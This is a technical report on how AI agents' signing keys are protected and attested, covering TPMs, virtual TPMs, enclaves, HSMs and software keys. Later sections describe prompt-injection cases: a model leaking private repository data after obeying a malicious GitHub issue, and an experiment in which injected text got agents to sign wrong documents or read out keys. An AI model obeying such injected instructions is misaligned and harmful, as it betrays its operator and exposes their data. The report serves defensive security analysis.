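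A service can check the evidence itself instead of relying on a registrar, but it still has to trust the maker and the firmware. It also loses access to the registry's record of which devices other registrars have already enrolled.

### When there is no usable RSA-2048 certificate

If a TPM has no suitable certificate, an AIRS registrar must abandon the sovereign enrolment. Even a genuine TPM may lack one, because its maker may have certified only an elliptic-curve EK, or an RSA EK from a template other than the low-range one that AIRS needs. The Trusted Computing Group's *EK Credential Profile For TPM Family 2.0* (2022) notes that the group removed a rule requiring RSA-2048 EKs in TPMs for Windows machines to use the low-range template, and now refers readers to the operating system's requirements. A TPM could therefore follow the profile and still fail. If a suitable certificate exists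 but is not stored on the chip, the registrar can accept one from the maker's website. Drake does not estimate how many TPMs would fail.

The owner of such a machine can buy a physical token, which has the same rank in AIRS, or enrol a software key in the declared tier. Adding another maker to the list of accepted roots wouldn't help, because a new kind of TPM anchor needs a revision of the draft.

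A company that enrols its own machines has a simpler option. SPIRL's *TPM Endorsement Key*, the documentation for a product that gives identities to running software, describes how an administrator can list the SHA-256 hashes of trusted EK public keys instead of relying on makers' certificates. The administrator can record the hash when a machine arrives and use it to recognise the machine's TPM from then on. The hash doesn't show that the EK is in a physical chip, so the administrator has to know this from handling the machine. A service that deals with strangers' agents hasn't handled their machines, so it needs the maker's certificate.

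## What stands behind a virtual TPM, an enclave key or a software key?

The evidence for a physical TPM or security token traces back to the company that built and certified the device. A cloud operator's software creates a virtual TPM in moments, and the same operator usually supplies the evidence about it. An enclave key has a hardware maker behind it, but not every maker lets outsiders check it. A software key comes with no evidence of where it is stored, so a service can get, at most, someone's assurance about whose key it is.

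### A TPM made of software

In *vTPM*, Berger, Cáceres and colleagues (2006) implemented the entire TPM specification of the time in software, so that every virtual machine on a computer could have its own TPM. A manager program in one privileged virtual machine created a vTPM for each of the others and passed on their commands. The manager added a four-byte number to each command to identify the sender. Because the manager added the number itself, no machine could address another's vTPM. Each vTPM had its own EK and set of keys, none derived from the computer's physical TPM.

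A vTPM normally keeps its seeds in a file on the host while the machine is off. The design in *vTPM* encrypted this file with a key protected by the physical TPM. Many later vTPMs also use a file. Hosts often encrypt it, according to *SoK* (Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues, 2025), a study of cloud machines that are supposed to keep the cloud operator out. Encryption alone does not stop somebody from replacing the file with an older copy.

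The hypervisor's operator runs the program that creates the key, so the operator could copy the key. Software inside the virtual machine can only request signatures, as with a physical TPM, so the key is better protected than it would be in an ordinary file.

A vTPM's value to a service depends on who operates the hypervisor. If an agent runs on a large cloud, the party that could copy its key is a company with little reason to help one customer cheat. If the agent's owner also runs the hypervisor, the owner controls the vTPM, and its evidence is no more reliable than the owner's word. Berger and colleagues partly anticipated this problem in *vTPM*, which requires that outsiders can clearly tell a vTPM from a physical TPM, for instance by having the certificate issuer mark the difference in the certificate.

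### Copying a key that cannot be exported

A key in a vTPM can have the fixedTPM attribute, which means it can never move to another TPM. The vTPM enforces this by providing no command that releases the key. But copying the state file copies the whole TPM, including its seed. The copy therefore derives the same EK and AK from the standard templates, including keys that software had erased after use. Both copies would pass credential activation, and neither breaks the fixedTPM rule, because each has the seed that the key belongs to.

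Cloud operators and their customers copy machines all the time, for ordinary reasons:

- A snapshot saves a machine's disk and sometimes its memory and devices. If the snapshot includes the vTPM, restoring it brings back any key that the vTPM has deleted since, and resets any counter that was supposed only to go up.
- A clone is a second machine started from the same saved state. If the state includes the vTPM, two agents can sign with one key, and a service sees a single agent.
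- Migration moves a machine to another host. The vTPM has to move too, and the key stays unique only if the old host destroys its copy.

Agents give people a new reason to make clones. *TClone* (2026) describes a system that copies an agent's desktop so that software can fork the workspace into branches, select one and roll back the others. By design, it versions credentials together with the browser's state, the applications' memory and the files. If such a system also copied a vTPM, every branch could sign as the same agent at the same time. Without the vTPM, the branches couldn't use the key.

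Berger and colleagues designed a migration protocol to keep a vTPM unique. The destination creates an empty vTPM and a random number, and the source locks itself to that number. The source then exports its state piece by piece, encrypted and labelled with the number, and each piece becomes inaccessible at the source once exported. The destination accepts the state only if the number matches and a running hash shows that nothing is missing. This works as long as both vTPM programs follow the protocol. An operator who had modified the source's program could keep a copy without the destination being able to detect it.

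Some current procedures are much less strict. According to Microsoft's instructions, an administrator who wants to move a virtual machine with a vTPM between two servers running the company's Hyper-V hypervisor exports two certificates from the old server to a file, along with the private keys that protect the vTPM.

A vTPM's keys can also disappear. Some machines in Azure, Microsoft's cloud, run on temporary disks. Microsoft warns in its *Trusted Launch FAQ* that keys the vTPM makes after such a machine is created may not survive if the operator reimages the machine or moves it off faulty hardware. An agent that kept its only identity key in that vTPM could lose it without any attack.

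### Who certifies the vTPM's key

A maker's certificate for an EK assures a checker that the key is in a chip. A vTPM's certificate needs a different basis, and *vTPM* compares several options. The host's physical TPM can sign a statement about the vTPM's EK, which links it to real hardware. Migration breaks that link because the new host has a different TPM, so the old EK certificate has to be revoked and the vTPM needs a new EK. The physical TPM can instead sign a statement about the vTPM's attestation key. Then only the attestation keys need replacing after migration, but the software in the virtual machine can't get their certificates in the usual way. A local authority can also sign the EK, and that certificate survives migration because it isn't tied to any hardware.

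EVE-OS, an operating system for computers outside data centres, follows the hardware-linked approach. It creates an attestation key in the physical TPM and uses it to sign each vTPM's EK. *EVE-OS Virtual TPM*, documentation from ZEDEDA, a company that supports the system, lists preventing cloned identities as one purpose. A vTPM copied to another computer would keep its old EK, but the signature on that EK would come from the original computer's physical TPM rather than the new one's.

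Many companies run their own virtual machines on VMware's vSphere. When an administrator adds a vTPM to a machine, VMware's certificate authority issues an EK certificate, according to VMware. This authority is part of the customer's own management server, so the customer is in effect the TPM's maker. The certificate is therefore useful inside the company but gives an outside service very little assurance.

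On the large public clouds, the checker often asks the operator directly. Google Cloud lets a customer look up the public EK of a Shielded VM, its standard machine with a vTPM, through its API. The sample response contains an encryption key and a signing key, both without a certificate. The checker needs a permission that the machine's owner can grant. *Snippet which uses GCE Compute API to retrieve the ekCert*, a developer's example, shows an owner granting it to a verifier at another domain, which then uses the key from Google as its trust anchor. The title also mentions an EK certificate, so Google may supply one for some machines.

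Amazon's virtual TPM is called NitroTPM. In May 2024, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, introduced a command that returns a machine's public EK (AWS, 2024). As on Google Cloud, the checker believes the key because it came from the operator over a secure connection. AWS's *Get the NitroTPM Attestation Document* (2025) describes a later addition, a document that a running machine can request. Amazon's infrastructure signs the document, which contains measurements of the machine's software.

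Azure's Trusted Launch gives each virtual machine its own TPM instance in a secure environment outside the machine, according to Microsoft's *Trusted launch for Azure virtual machines*. Microsoft runs this vTPM, so a checker has to trust Microsoft. On Azure's confidential machines, Microsoft issues a certificate for the attestation key (AK) instead of the endorsement key (EK). Eisoldt and colleagues verified one of these certificates using a key from an Azure help page, but they found the issuing authority poorly documented and couldn't confirm any link between the AK and the EK.

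For a service that deals with strangers' agents, checking a certificate is easier than looking up a key in the operator's interface. An agent can send the certificate with its other evidence, and a service that trusts the issuer can check it immediately. To look up a key, the service needs permission from each agent's owner and separate code for each cloud. In both cases, only the operator vouches for the key.

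### Moving the chain to the processor's maker

A confidential machine can remove the cloud operator from this chain, at least in principle. AMD's SEV-SNP encrypts a virtual machine's memory with a key that only a separate security processor on the chip knows. It also divides the machine into four privilege levels, of which level 0 is the most powerful. Narayanan, Almási and colleagues (2023), in *Remote attestation of SEV-SNP confidential VMs using e-vTPMs*, built a vTPM that runs at level 0, with the operating system at a lower level. Neither the host nor the agent's own operating system can read its keys. A checker can verify it as follows:

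1. As the host loads the machine, the security processor takes a hash of the starting software, including the vTPM. This hash is called the launch measurement.
2. The vTPM starts and creates an EK from the processor's hardware random number generator, whose output the host can't influence.
3. The vTPM asks the security processor for a report. A report has 64 bytes of space for the requester's own data, and the vTPM puts a hash of its public EK there.
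4. The security processor signs the report, which contains the launch measurement, the requester's privilege level and the hash. A certificate chain links the signing key to AMD's root.
5. The vTPM stores the report where a physical TPM would keep its EK certificate. The checker verifies AMD's signature, compares the measurement with that of the published code, and confirms that the hash matches the EK and that the request came from level 0.

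The privilege level matters because other software in the machine can also request reports and put any data in the 64 bytes. A malicious operating system could insert the hash of a key stored in a file. That report would also have a valid AMD signature, but it would show the wrong privilege level.

After this, credential activation works as it does for a physical TPM. Narayanan and colleagues tested the design with Keylime, an open-source attestation program, and had to change little more than the code that checks the EK. The checker has to trust AMD's hardware and the people who wrote the vTPM's code. The code is public, so anyone can rebuild it and compare the measurement. The cloud operator can still switch the machine off.

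Intel's equivalent, TDX, also has 64 bytes in its report for the requester's data. An Intel enclave on the same computer signs the report, and Intel certifies that computer's key. Intel (2025) runs a verifier that can check vTPM evidence from TDX machines on Azure, so a service doesn't have to use Microsoft's.

AMD's reports are signed with one of two kinds of key. One is specific to the chip and identifies the processor. The other, which Amazon uses, is derived from a seed that AMD keeps for each cloud operator. This key lets the operator move machines between processors, but it identifies only the operator, not the chip. With either key, a valid report doesn't show that an agent has a processor to itself.

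### What happens when the machine restarts

Narayanan and colleagues deliberately gave their vTPM no permanent storage, so it creates a new seed, and with it a new EK and AK, at every start. This avoids the problem of old or stolen state files, and the design works well for checking which software a machine has loaded.

It is a poor place for an agent's only identity key, because a restart destroys the key and leaves the agent with a new one that no service has seen before. AIRS lets an agent add a new key to its identity only if an already enrolled key authorises the change, so an agent without a backup key would permanently lose control of its identity.

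The owner can avoid this by storing an encrypted key elsewhere and having a service release it once the machine has produced an acceptable report. The owner must then trust that service as well. Azure's confidential machines keep their vTPM's state between restarts in roughly this way. According to Narayanan and colleagues, Azure's attestation service issues a token that decrypts both the vTPM's state and the disk. Recovering the key therefore depends on Microsoft's service.

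A vTPM's saved state also needs protection against rollback, in which someone restores an old version. SvTPM, another research design, runs each vTPM in an Intel SGX enclave and encrypts its state so that only the enclave can read it. Narayanan and colleagues list SvTPM as protected against rollback. Their own design doesn't need this protection because it saves no state.

### How far the chain has moved in practice

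Eisoldt and colleagues examined five confidential-computing products from Azure, AWS and Google in early 2025 and found that none of them let a customer rely on the processor's maker alone.

Azure came closest on the vTPM itself, which runs inside the confidential machine in a layer of Microsoft software called a paravisor. Microsoft states that the hardware report covers the paravisor, the vTPM and the machine's firmware, and includes the AK's public half, so the chain does reach AMD or Intel. But the AMD-based product ran a closed-source paravisor, so an outsider could compare its measurement only with a value from Microsoft and couldn't find out what the measured code did. Microsoft was developing an open-source version, OpenHCL, which wasn't yet in use. The paravisor also requested the hardware report only once, at startup, and stored it, so the report wasn't fresh.

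On AWS, by contrast, the firmware was open source, and Eisoldt and colleagues could reproduce the measurement. However, NitroTPM runs outside the confidential machine, under the hypervisor, so using it means trusting Amazon again. Google's firmware was closed, and the researchers found no information on where its vTPM ran.

These findings are damaging if the aim is to keep secrets from the cloud operator, as the products are advertised to do. But a service that checks agents is usually guarding against the agent's owner. The owner of an Azure machine can't get an AMD-signed report that shows the expected measurement for an altered paravisor. The owner would need Microsoft's help, or a flaw in the hardware or the paravisor, to pass off a key in a file as a vTPM key. The attestation is therefore useful evidence for a service that already trusts Microsoft, even though it doesn't meet the standard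 Eisoldt and colleagues set.

For both purposes, the measurement is also limited because it only identifies software. Two machines started from the same image may have the same measurement, and only a key bound into the report can distinguish them. In four of the five products, the owner could not give the machine a unique identity when it started, which could allow one machine to impersonate another.

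### Enclave keys with the maker's attestation

Some enclaves hold only keys. Apple's Secure Enclave creates a key when an app requests one, and signs with it without releasing the private half. Where the maker offers attestation, its servers or a key in the hardware certify this. Apple's service, App Attest, works roughly as follows. The app requests a new key in the Secure Enclave. The app's own server sends a fresh challenge, and the device sends Apple a hash of it. Apple returns a certificate for the key that covers the challenge and the app's identifier. The server then checks that the certificate chain ends at Apple's root and that the challenge, key and app are the right ones.

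A valid result shows that the key is in the Secure Enclave of a genuine Apple device and that a particular developer's app created it. A TPM's AK certificate doesn't identify the software meant to use the key. However, the result doesn't give the server a permanent device number, and reinstalling the app leads to a new key, so several valid keys may come from one device. Drake ranks Apple's Secure Enclave with vTPMs for this reason.

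App Attest is designed for developers who want to recognise their own apps. An agent running as a script on a laptop is not such an app, and a registrar that has never dealt with the agent's developer can't simply request an attestation for the agent's key.

Enclaves that also run code, such as Intel's SGX, can offer evidence to anyone. Their reports contain a measurement of the code and a short field for the requester's data, as in a confidential machine. If the code creates a key inside the enclave and puts the key's hash in that field, a checker can link the key to the code. The checker still has to know that code with this measurement doesn't release its keys, because an enclave program can be written to reveal its key on request, and the processor's maker would sign a report for it anyway.

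### Trust on first use

If a platform offers no attestation that a registrar can check, AIRS allows the registrar to enrol an enclave key by trust on first use. The registrar accepts whatever key appears at first contact and requires the same key afterwards. SSH users do something similar when they accept a server's key the first time they connect and get a warning if it changes.

At enrolment, the registrar sends a random challenge. The agent's software returns only a public key, a signature on the challenge and a statement that the key is in an enclave. The signature would also verify if an ordinary program had created the same type of key in a file, and any program can send the statement.

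The registrar gets continuity, meaning that whoever signs next month has access to the key that signed today. This helps build a reputation, but a software key in the declared tier provides the same continuity. The enclave label adds only a claim by the agent's own software, and an operator who would gain from a higher tier has an incentive to make that claim.

Drake requires registrars to use the maker's attestation where available, or another proof that they describe in a published policy. A service concerned about key copying can check that policy to see what the enclave label means on each platform.

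### Cloud key services and hardware security modules

A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant machine that creates keys and signs with them for many users. Cloud key services commonly run on HSMs that the operator owns. The agent sends a hash of a message over the network and gets back a signature, so the key is never on the agent's computer and malware there can't copy it.

The evidence that hardware protects a key is often weaker than the protection itself. A checker needs a statement from the operator to know that a key is in the service. Some HSMs can also attest to a key themselves, with a certificate chain to their maker, much as a PIV token does. Many services let customers import keys made elsewhere. The HSM would protect an imported key from then on, but the customer might still have the original. A useful statement must therefore show that the HSM generated the key,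 as sensitiveDataOrigin does for a TPM.

In AIRS, Drake places a key held in a cloud key service or an HSM in the virtual tier unless separate evidence ties it to its own physical unit. One HSM can be divided into many partitions, each holding many keys, so a new key or partition doesn't indicate a new machine. The rule is consistent with ranking by scarcity, even though this expensive equipment is likely to resist theft better than a laptop's TPM. A service that only wants to prevent copying can choose to treat a well-attested HSM key as equal to a TPM key.

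A thief who steals an agent's login to a key service can request signatures too. Amazon now offers a way to tie the login to a particular machine state. According to AWS (2025), a customer builds a machine image and a reference measurement of everything in it. NitroTPM measures the running machine, and the key service can refuse requests unless the two measurements match. The thief then needs a machine running the approved image as well as the stolen login.

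How safe the agent's key is depends on which operation the customer protects this way. If the key service signs inside its own HSM, the key stays there. If the service decrypts a stored key and returns it to the approved machine, the key is then in the memory of the agent's software, and any flaw in that software could expose it. In both cases Amazon runs the hypervisor, the vTPM and the key service, so the whole chain depends on one company.

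### What protects a software key

The agent's own program creates a software key, and any program that can read the key file can copy the key. File permissions keep out only other ordinary accounts, and backups and disk images also contain copies.

Operating-system keychains improve on this to varying degrees. A keychain encrypts stored secrets, typically under a key that becomes available when the user logs in, so a thief with only the disk can't read them. After login, macOS can restrict an item to particular apps and ask the user before another app reads it. On Windows and many Linux desktops, any program running as the user can generally retrieve the user's secrets, including an agent with command-line access and any program it starts. On a server there may be nobody to log in, so operators often leave the keychain's password in a file, and a thief who copies both the file and the keychain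 can read the secrets.

A service cannot observe any of this, so AIRS assigns the same declared tier to a key in a well-guarded keychain and a key in a plain file.

A common way to name such a key is to hash it. Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, give each agent a key pair and use the SHA-256 hash of the public key as its identifier. No one has to issue these identifiers, and claiming one requires a key that produces the same hash. Their simulation shortens the hash to 64 bits, but they note that a real deployment would use all 256.

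The full length matters here because their certificates contain the identifier and not the public key. An attacker could generate keys until one matched an existing identifier, and that key would then fit the agent's certificate. With 64 bits, matching one particular agent takes about 1.8 × 10^19 attempts. Matching any one of a million agents takes about 1.8 × 10^13, which a thousand processor cores that each try 100,000 keys per second would finish in about two days. With 256 bits, the same search would take around 10^71 attempts.

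A hash only connects a name to a key, and anyone can generate a million keys and have a million valid names. The name also changes whenever the key does, so services no longer recognize an agent that has replaced a stolen key. Nguyen and Husain leave key replacement out of their design. AIRS avoids the problem by having the registry assign a permanent identifier, to which an agent can attach new keys.

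### Who can vouch for a software key

An organisation can vouch for an agent's key even without hardware attestation. It can state who the key belongs to, but a service generally has to trust the organisation's own account of how well it protects the key.

In Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard for identifying automated visitors to websites, the agent signs each web request and names a domain. The service downloads a list of public keys from a fixed address on that domain, finds the matching key and checks the signature. A valid signature shows that whoever controls the domain accepts the key as its own. The service has to trust the domain's owner and the companies that manage domain names and issue website certificates. If somebody steals a key, the owner can remove it from the list, but a service that has saved an older list may accept the key a little longer.

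Drake argues against using domains as permanent identities because owners lease them and can let them lapse. A new owner could then publish a new list and take over the old agent's reputation. The objection is fair for an agent meant to outlast its operator, but for a shop checking whether a visitor belongs to a well-known search company, the company's current domain is the right thing to check.

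Inside organisations, workload identity systems do a similar job. SPIFFE is an open standard for giving running software a cryptographic identity, and SPIRE is its reference implementation. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026), which proposes a framework for managing machine identities, calls SPIFFE the recommended standard for agents in companies. A small SPIRE program on each machine first proves to a central server which machine it is on, for example with a cloud operator's signed statement or a TPM. When the agent's process asks for an identity, the program looks up the process's properties in the operating system, such as the account it runs under. If they match an administrator's rule, the process gets a key and a certificate that typically expires within hours.

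The key is usually an ordinary software key in the process's memory. A stolen key has limited use because the certificate soon expires and the thief can't renew it from another machine. Zou and colleagues object that the identity covers only the running instance, not the developer, the code package or the operator behind it. An outside service also has to decide whether to trust the organisation's server, since the organisation sets the rules about which process gets which identity.

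Nguyen and Husain extend this to several organisations, each with its own certificate authority that may vouch only for that organisation's agents. They simulated eight organisations and tested attacks on two of them, with five language models as the agents. When an attacker used a certificate from an authority outside the group, the signature check didn't help, because the attacker had a real key. The models refused 56% of these attempts, and the rest succeeded. Once the system also checked the issuer, it stopped every attempt.

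The experiment doesn't test theft of a private key, the main weakness of a software key. The simulation created and checked signatures in a single process, so Nguyen and Husain argued, rather than tested, that a stolen certificate is useless without its key. A thief who also had the key would pass both checks. Each agent in their system also signs a report of its model, tools and instructions. If the same software key signs the report, the thief can copy the approved values and sign those too.

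### Whom the checker has to trust

The table covers the case where the service checks the evidence itself. If a registrar or identity provider checks it instead, the service has to trust that party as well.

| Anchor | Who creates the key | Who could copy it | Who signs the evidence | Whom the checker must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical TPM or token | The device | Nobody, unless the device has a flaw | The device's maker | The maker and the firmware's authors |
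| vTPM run by the host | The host's software | The hypervisor's operator | The operator, or nobody if the checker looks the key up | The operator |
| vTPM in a confidential machine, public code | The vTPM code in the machine | Nobody, unless the processor or code has a flaw | The processor's maker | The processor's maker and the code's authors |
| vTPM in a confidential machine, operator's closed code | The operator's code in the machine | The operator, if its code allows this | The processor's maker and the operator | Both |
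| Enclave key with attestation | The enclave | Nobody, unless the enclave or its code has a flaw | The enclave's maker | The maker, and the authors of any code in the enclave |
| Enclave key by trust on first use | Unknown | Unknown | Nobody | The agent's own software |
| Cloud key service or HSM | The HSM, or the customer if imported | The operator if its controls fail, and the customer if imported | The operator, sometimes the HSM's maker | The operator, and the HSM's maker if it signs |
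| Software key alone | The agent's software | Anyone who can read the file | Nobody | The agent's operator |
| Software key listed on a domain | The agent's software | Anyone who can read the file | The domain's owner, by publishing the list | The domain's owner and the domain name system |
| Software key from SPIFFE | The identity system's software | Anyone who can read the process's memory | The organisation's identity server | The organisation, and whoever vouched for the machine |

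## What does a non-exportable key guarantee, and what does it not?

Hardware that holds an agent's private key normally lets software use the key but not copy it. If the device created the key itself and has no flaw that releases it, someone who reads everything on the computer's disk and in its memory still can't sign as the agent from another computer. A non-exportable key does not stop someone who can get the device itself to sign.

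### What the owner gains

If a thief obtains a backup of an agent's disk and the key is in a file, the thief can sign as the agent immediately. A TPM key may be in the backup too, because software often stores TPM keys on disk in encrypted form. But only the TPM that the key belongs to can decrypt it, so the thief can't use the copy.

A non-exportable key also makes it easier to clean up after an intrusion, because an intruder who loses access to the machine loses the ability to sign. If an intruder could have read a software key, its owner has to assume the intruder copied it and get every service to stop accepting it. CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), a US government alert about a worm in the largest registry of JavaScript packages, advised replacing all developer credentials immediately. People are often slow to do this. GitGuardian (2025), a company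 that searches for leaked secrets, found that about half of the secrets stolen in the attack on the build tool Nx still worked when it checked them.

Some effects of the intrusion can outlast the clean-up. Access tokens work until they expire. The intruder may have used the agent's key to enrol a key of their own, which AIRS permits when an enrolled key authorises it, or collected signatures to use later. IETF's *RFC 9449*, the standard for DPoP, describes how hostile code in a web application could create proofs dated in the future and send them out with a token. A service can prevent this by requiring each proof to include an unpredictable value that the service has just chosen. The owner should still revoke the agent's tokens and check which keys its account lists, but can keep the original key.

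Third, a non-exportable key makes signatures easier to attribute. Each signature points to one device, so the device's owner can't plausibly claim that someone copied the key. The owner can still claim, perhaps correctly, that malware on the device used the key, but an investigator knows which machine to examine.

### The device signs for whoever can ask

An agent might publish software from a developer's laptop and sign each release with a TPM key. If the developer installs a package with a malicious install script, the script runs under the developer's account, so it can usually have the TPM sign a backdoored release, and the signature is as valid as any other. The attacker can also work remotely by sending challenges to the script and getting signatures back. TPMs are slow, but this offers little protection. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (Sambrook and Sovio, 2026)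 reports about 341 milliseconds per RSA signature on one TPM, which still allows more than 10,000 signatures an hour.

The TPM can't distinguish the agent from the script, because it receives commands without reliable evidence of which program sent them. Putting a password on the key doesn't help much, because an unattended agent has to get the password from somewhere, and malware running under the same account can usually get it from the same place. Drake acknowledges in revision 05 of AIRS that malware on the legitimate host may be able to act as the agent.

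The attacker may not need malware. Suppose an operator asks an agent to read some emails and sign a contract, and one email contains an instruction to sign a different contract first. If the model obeys, the request comes from the right program on the right machine, and the signature comes from the right key. Even a perfect check on which program sent the request would let it through. Security researchers call a program a confused deputy when someone who lacks its authority tricks it into using that authority. Sambrook and Sovio argue that moving a key into hardware changes the attacker's task from reading the key to convincing the agent to use it.

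### What a valid signature leaves open

An operator could replace an agent's model with a cheaper one, or sell the business, and the agent's new signatures would still verify. Drake's draft lists software, model, behaviour and safety among the things an AIRS identity does not imply.

The identity also goes with the device if someone steals it. A thief who takes a security token may still need its PIN, but an unattended agent typically has the PIN stored on its computer, so a thief who takes both the token and the computer can sign. Under Drake's rules, an owner who has enrolled a second key can use it to disable the stolen one. Without a second key, the owner can't recover the identity, because neither proof of ownership nor a list of stolen devices can replace the missing key. The thief could keep signing until each service separately stopped accepting the identity.

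Selling a computer raises a similar problem. Drake expects the seller to disable the key or retire the identity first. The registry keeps the TPM reserved afterwards, so the buyer can't use it to enrol in the sovereign tier.

If a token is stolen, it can be irrelevant where the key is stored. For example, if an agent signs once in the morning to get a bearer token that lasts all day, and a program writes that token to a log, anyone who reads the log can use the token until the evening. They couldn't use a sender-constrained token without the key it is bound to.

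The guarantee is also weaker for an imported key, because a copy may remain in a backup after the developer deletes the original file. Sambrook and Sovio's design can accept imported keys but gives the strongest guarantee only to keys that the device generated.

### Putting checks in front of the key

Addressing most of these limits requires controls outside the chip. Ganesan's proposed Agent Authenticator is a separate program that holds the keys and decides whether to sign each request. It keeps a different key for each agent and each service. The software that launched the agent, not the model, identifies the service from the live encrypted connection. If an injected instruction sends the agent to a fake copy of GitHub, the authenticator has no key for that address. An attacker who captures a signature can't use it at another service.

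Separate keys don't prevent misuse at the services where the agent is supposed to work. To address this, Ganesan proposes mandates, which are statements signed by a named person that list the services and actions a key is for, the actions that need fresh approval, and an expiry date. The person signs the mandate with an ordinary passkey, using the mandate's hash as the challenge, so existing passkey devices work unchanged. An agent can delegate part of its authority to another agent if its mandate allows this, but it can't delegate more than it has.

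If a mandate requires approval for publishing a package, the exchange would go as follows:

1. The agent asks to publish. The authenticator checks that the mandate covers this service and action and has not expired.
2. The authenticator sends a summary of the action to the approver's phone.
3. The approver's passkey signs a hash of the full request, which includes the action and the service's challenge. The approval therefore covers this action only, and nobody can reuse it.
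4. The authenticator signs the request with the agent's key and sends both signatures to the service.
5. The service checks the signatures and the mandate, and then issues a short-lived token that works only with the agent's key.

Malware on the laptop can't produce the approver's signature, because that key is on the phone. But the approver may not know what they are approving. A passkey signs a hash, which nobody can read, so the approver relies on a readable summary from the authenticator. An attacker who controlled the authenticator might be able to show one action and get approval for another, although Ganesan's analysis excludes attackers with administrator rights on the developer's machine. A more ordinary risk is that people who see many requests stop reading them. Ganesan acknowledges this and calls for user studies.

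Measured software can also limit who can use the key. A TPM key, like a key in a confidential machine, can be set to work only if the computer started with the expected software. This check can catch a modified operating system, but it generally misses an install script that runs after startup. It also misses a malicious sentence in an email, because reading the email doesn't change any measurement.

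### Would it have stopped the known attacks?

Ganesan judges that the design would have blocked three of five incidents and contained the other two. These judgements are qualitative and apply to the design as a whole. The hardware alone does much less, as three of the incidents show.

The first was a demonstration by the security company Invariant Labs, described in *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025). The company set up repositories on GitHub and posted a malicious issue in a public one. A user then asked Claude 4 Opus, which could read the user's private repositories, to look at the open issues. The model followed the instructions in the malicious issue and published private information, including the user's salary. The agent used its own valid access and nobody stole a credential, so a non-exportable key would not have prevented the leak.

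A strict enough limit on what the agent may do would have helped. Ganesan expects a mandate for named repositories to contain the attack. This works if the mandate leaves out the private repositories, but a developer who wants one agent to work on public and private repositories would include both, and the leak would then be within the mandate's terms. Invariant Labs, which offers software for this purpose, suggests limiting each session to one repository, which would stop the leak in either case. Claude Desktop already asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, but many users choose "Always Allow" instead.

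On 26 August 2025, according to Choda, who writes about breaches of machine credentials, attackers used a stolen publishing token to release malicious versions of Nx. These searched developers' machines for secrets and uploaded them to public repositories in the victims' GitHub accounts. GitGuardian's detailed analysis counted 2,349 distinct secrets in 1,079 of these repositories, though its summary and Ganesan both describe the 1,079 as developers' machines. Two days later, the attackers used GitHub tokens that still worked to make 10,767 private repositories public.

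The most common secrets were for GitHub, npm, Amazon's cloud and OpenAI. Credentials for these services are often bearer secrets, and storing one in a chip wouldn't help much, because the agent has to retrieve it and send it to the service. For a chip to help much, the services would have had to accept signatures instead. If they all had, the malware would have found few secrets worth stealing, and the attackers couldn't have used the victims' credentials from their own computers two days later. Ganesan's verdict of "blocked" is reasonable for the theft, but the malware could still have used the hardware to sign requests while it was running. The hardware wouldn't have stopped a version that made repositories public directly from each victim's machine. Only a mandate or an approval step could have done that.

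Shai-Hulud is a worm that has returned in several versions. By September 2025 it had compromised over 500 npm packages, according to CISA. It stole developers' credentials, logged in to npm as those developers and published infected versions of their other packages. Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again* (2026) describes a version that appeared in August 2026 and hit more than 400 packages. Microsoft found that this version could publish with stolen npm tokens and, in some cases, through the victim's automated release process. Packages published through the release process could carry valid provenance, a signed record of how and where a package was built.

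Non-exportable publishing keys would have prevented attackers from using stolen credentials elsewhere. But a worm is already running on the machines that have the keys, and it could use each key there to sign the next infected release. Ganesan says the design would block Shai-Hulud because publishing needs human approval and because credentials don't work on other machines. Only the approval would help against a worm that adapted by signing on the infected machines.

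In May 2026, attackers compromised TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, even though it had no long-lived tokens to steal. The project already used two-factor login, short-lived publishing tokens and signed provenance, according to Endor Labs, a security company. SLSA (2026), a project that grades how well build systems resist tampering, reports that the attackers got their code into TanStack's release process through a shared cache. The code took a short-lived token from memory and published 84 malicious releases across 42 packages, all with valid provenance. If the release process had been able to request signatures from a hardware key, the attackers' code could have requested them too.

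SLSA recommends keeping the signing identity out of reach of the build process, much as Ganesan does for agents. A separate signer would still sign whatever a compromised build produced, so SLSA's stricter level also requires that one build can't tamper with a cache that another build uses. That requirement would have blocked this route.

### An experiment with a key store

Sambrook and Sovio built a system that measures the difference between protecting a key and controlling its use. Their agents request signatures from a key store through MCP, and the researchers hid malicious instructions in the content the agents read. Of the instructions' four goals, two were to sign a wrong document, one was to sign a planted document before starting the real task, and one was to read out a private key. They combined these goals with three ordinary tasks to make 12 scenarios. They ran each scenario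 four times on each of three models (gpt-oss-120b, Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash), both without the protection they were testing and with the full system, for 144 attempts in each condition.

| Attacker's goal | Attempts in each condition | Successes without protection | Successes with the full system | What stopped the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read out the private key | 36 | 8 (22.2%) | 0 | No key file to read |
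| Sign a wrong document | 72 | 16 (22.2%) | 0 | Hash check |
| Sign a planted document first | 36 | 2 (5.6%) | 0 | Hash check |
| All goals | 144 | 26 (18.1%) | 0 | |

"Without protection" means that the key was in an ordinary file for attempts at key theft, but for the other goals it means that the key was in the key store and only the checks above it were off. With the key store alone, therefore, 18 of 108 attempts (about 17%) still obtained a signature that the operator didn't want.

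A hash check brought this to zero. Before the agent reads anything, the operator registers the SHA-256 hash of the document to be signed, using a command that the agent can't call. The system then refuses to sign anything with a different hash. The check doesn't involve a language model, so it doesn't matter how persuasive the injected text is. With the full system running, the models attempted 10 ordinary tasks, and all 10 went through.

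The key theft result doesn't show whether hardware can resist a thief. The main runs used SoftHSM, a program that imitates a hardware key store, and the attack failed because the key file it targeted no longer existed in the researchers' test setup. Sambrook and Sovio also connected a real TPM, but only to check that the system worked with it and to measure speed. The hash check should work equally well with a TPM, since it runs before the request reaches the key.

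The researchers told the models to follow all instructions, which makes injection easier, so 18.1% is also not an estimate of how often agents in everyday use would be tricked. Even so, only one of 48 attempts succeeded against a fourth model, Minimax-M27, which the researchers left out of the combined figures.

An operator can't register a hash for a document that doesn't exist yet, such as a bug fix the agent hasn't written. In these cases, a second language model compares the request with the user's original instructions, and a person must then approve any request the model doesn't block. Sambrook and Sovio tested both steps with a different attack, which hides instructions in a tool's description.

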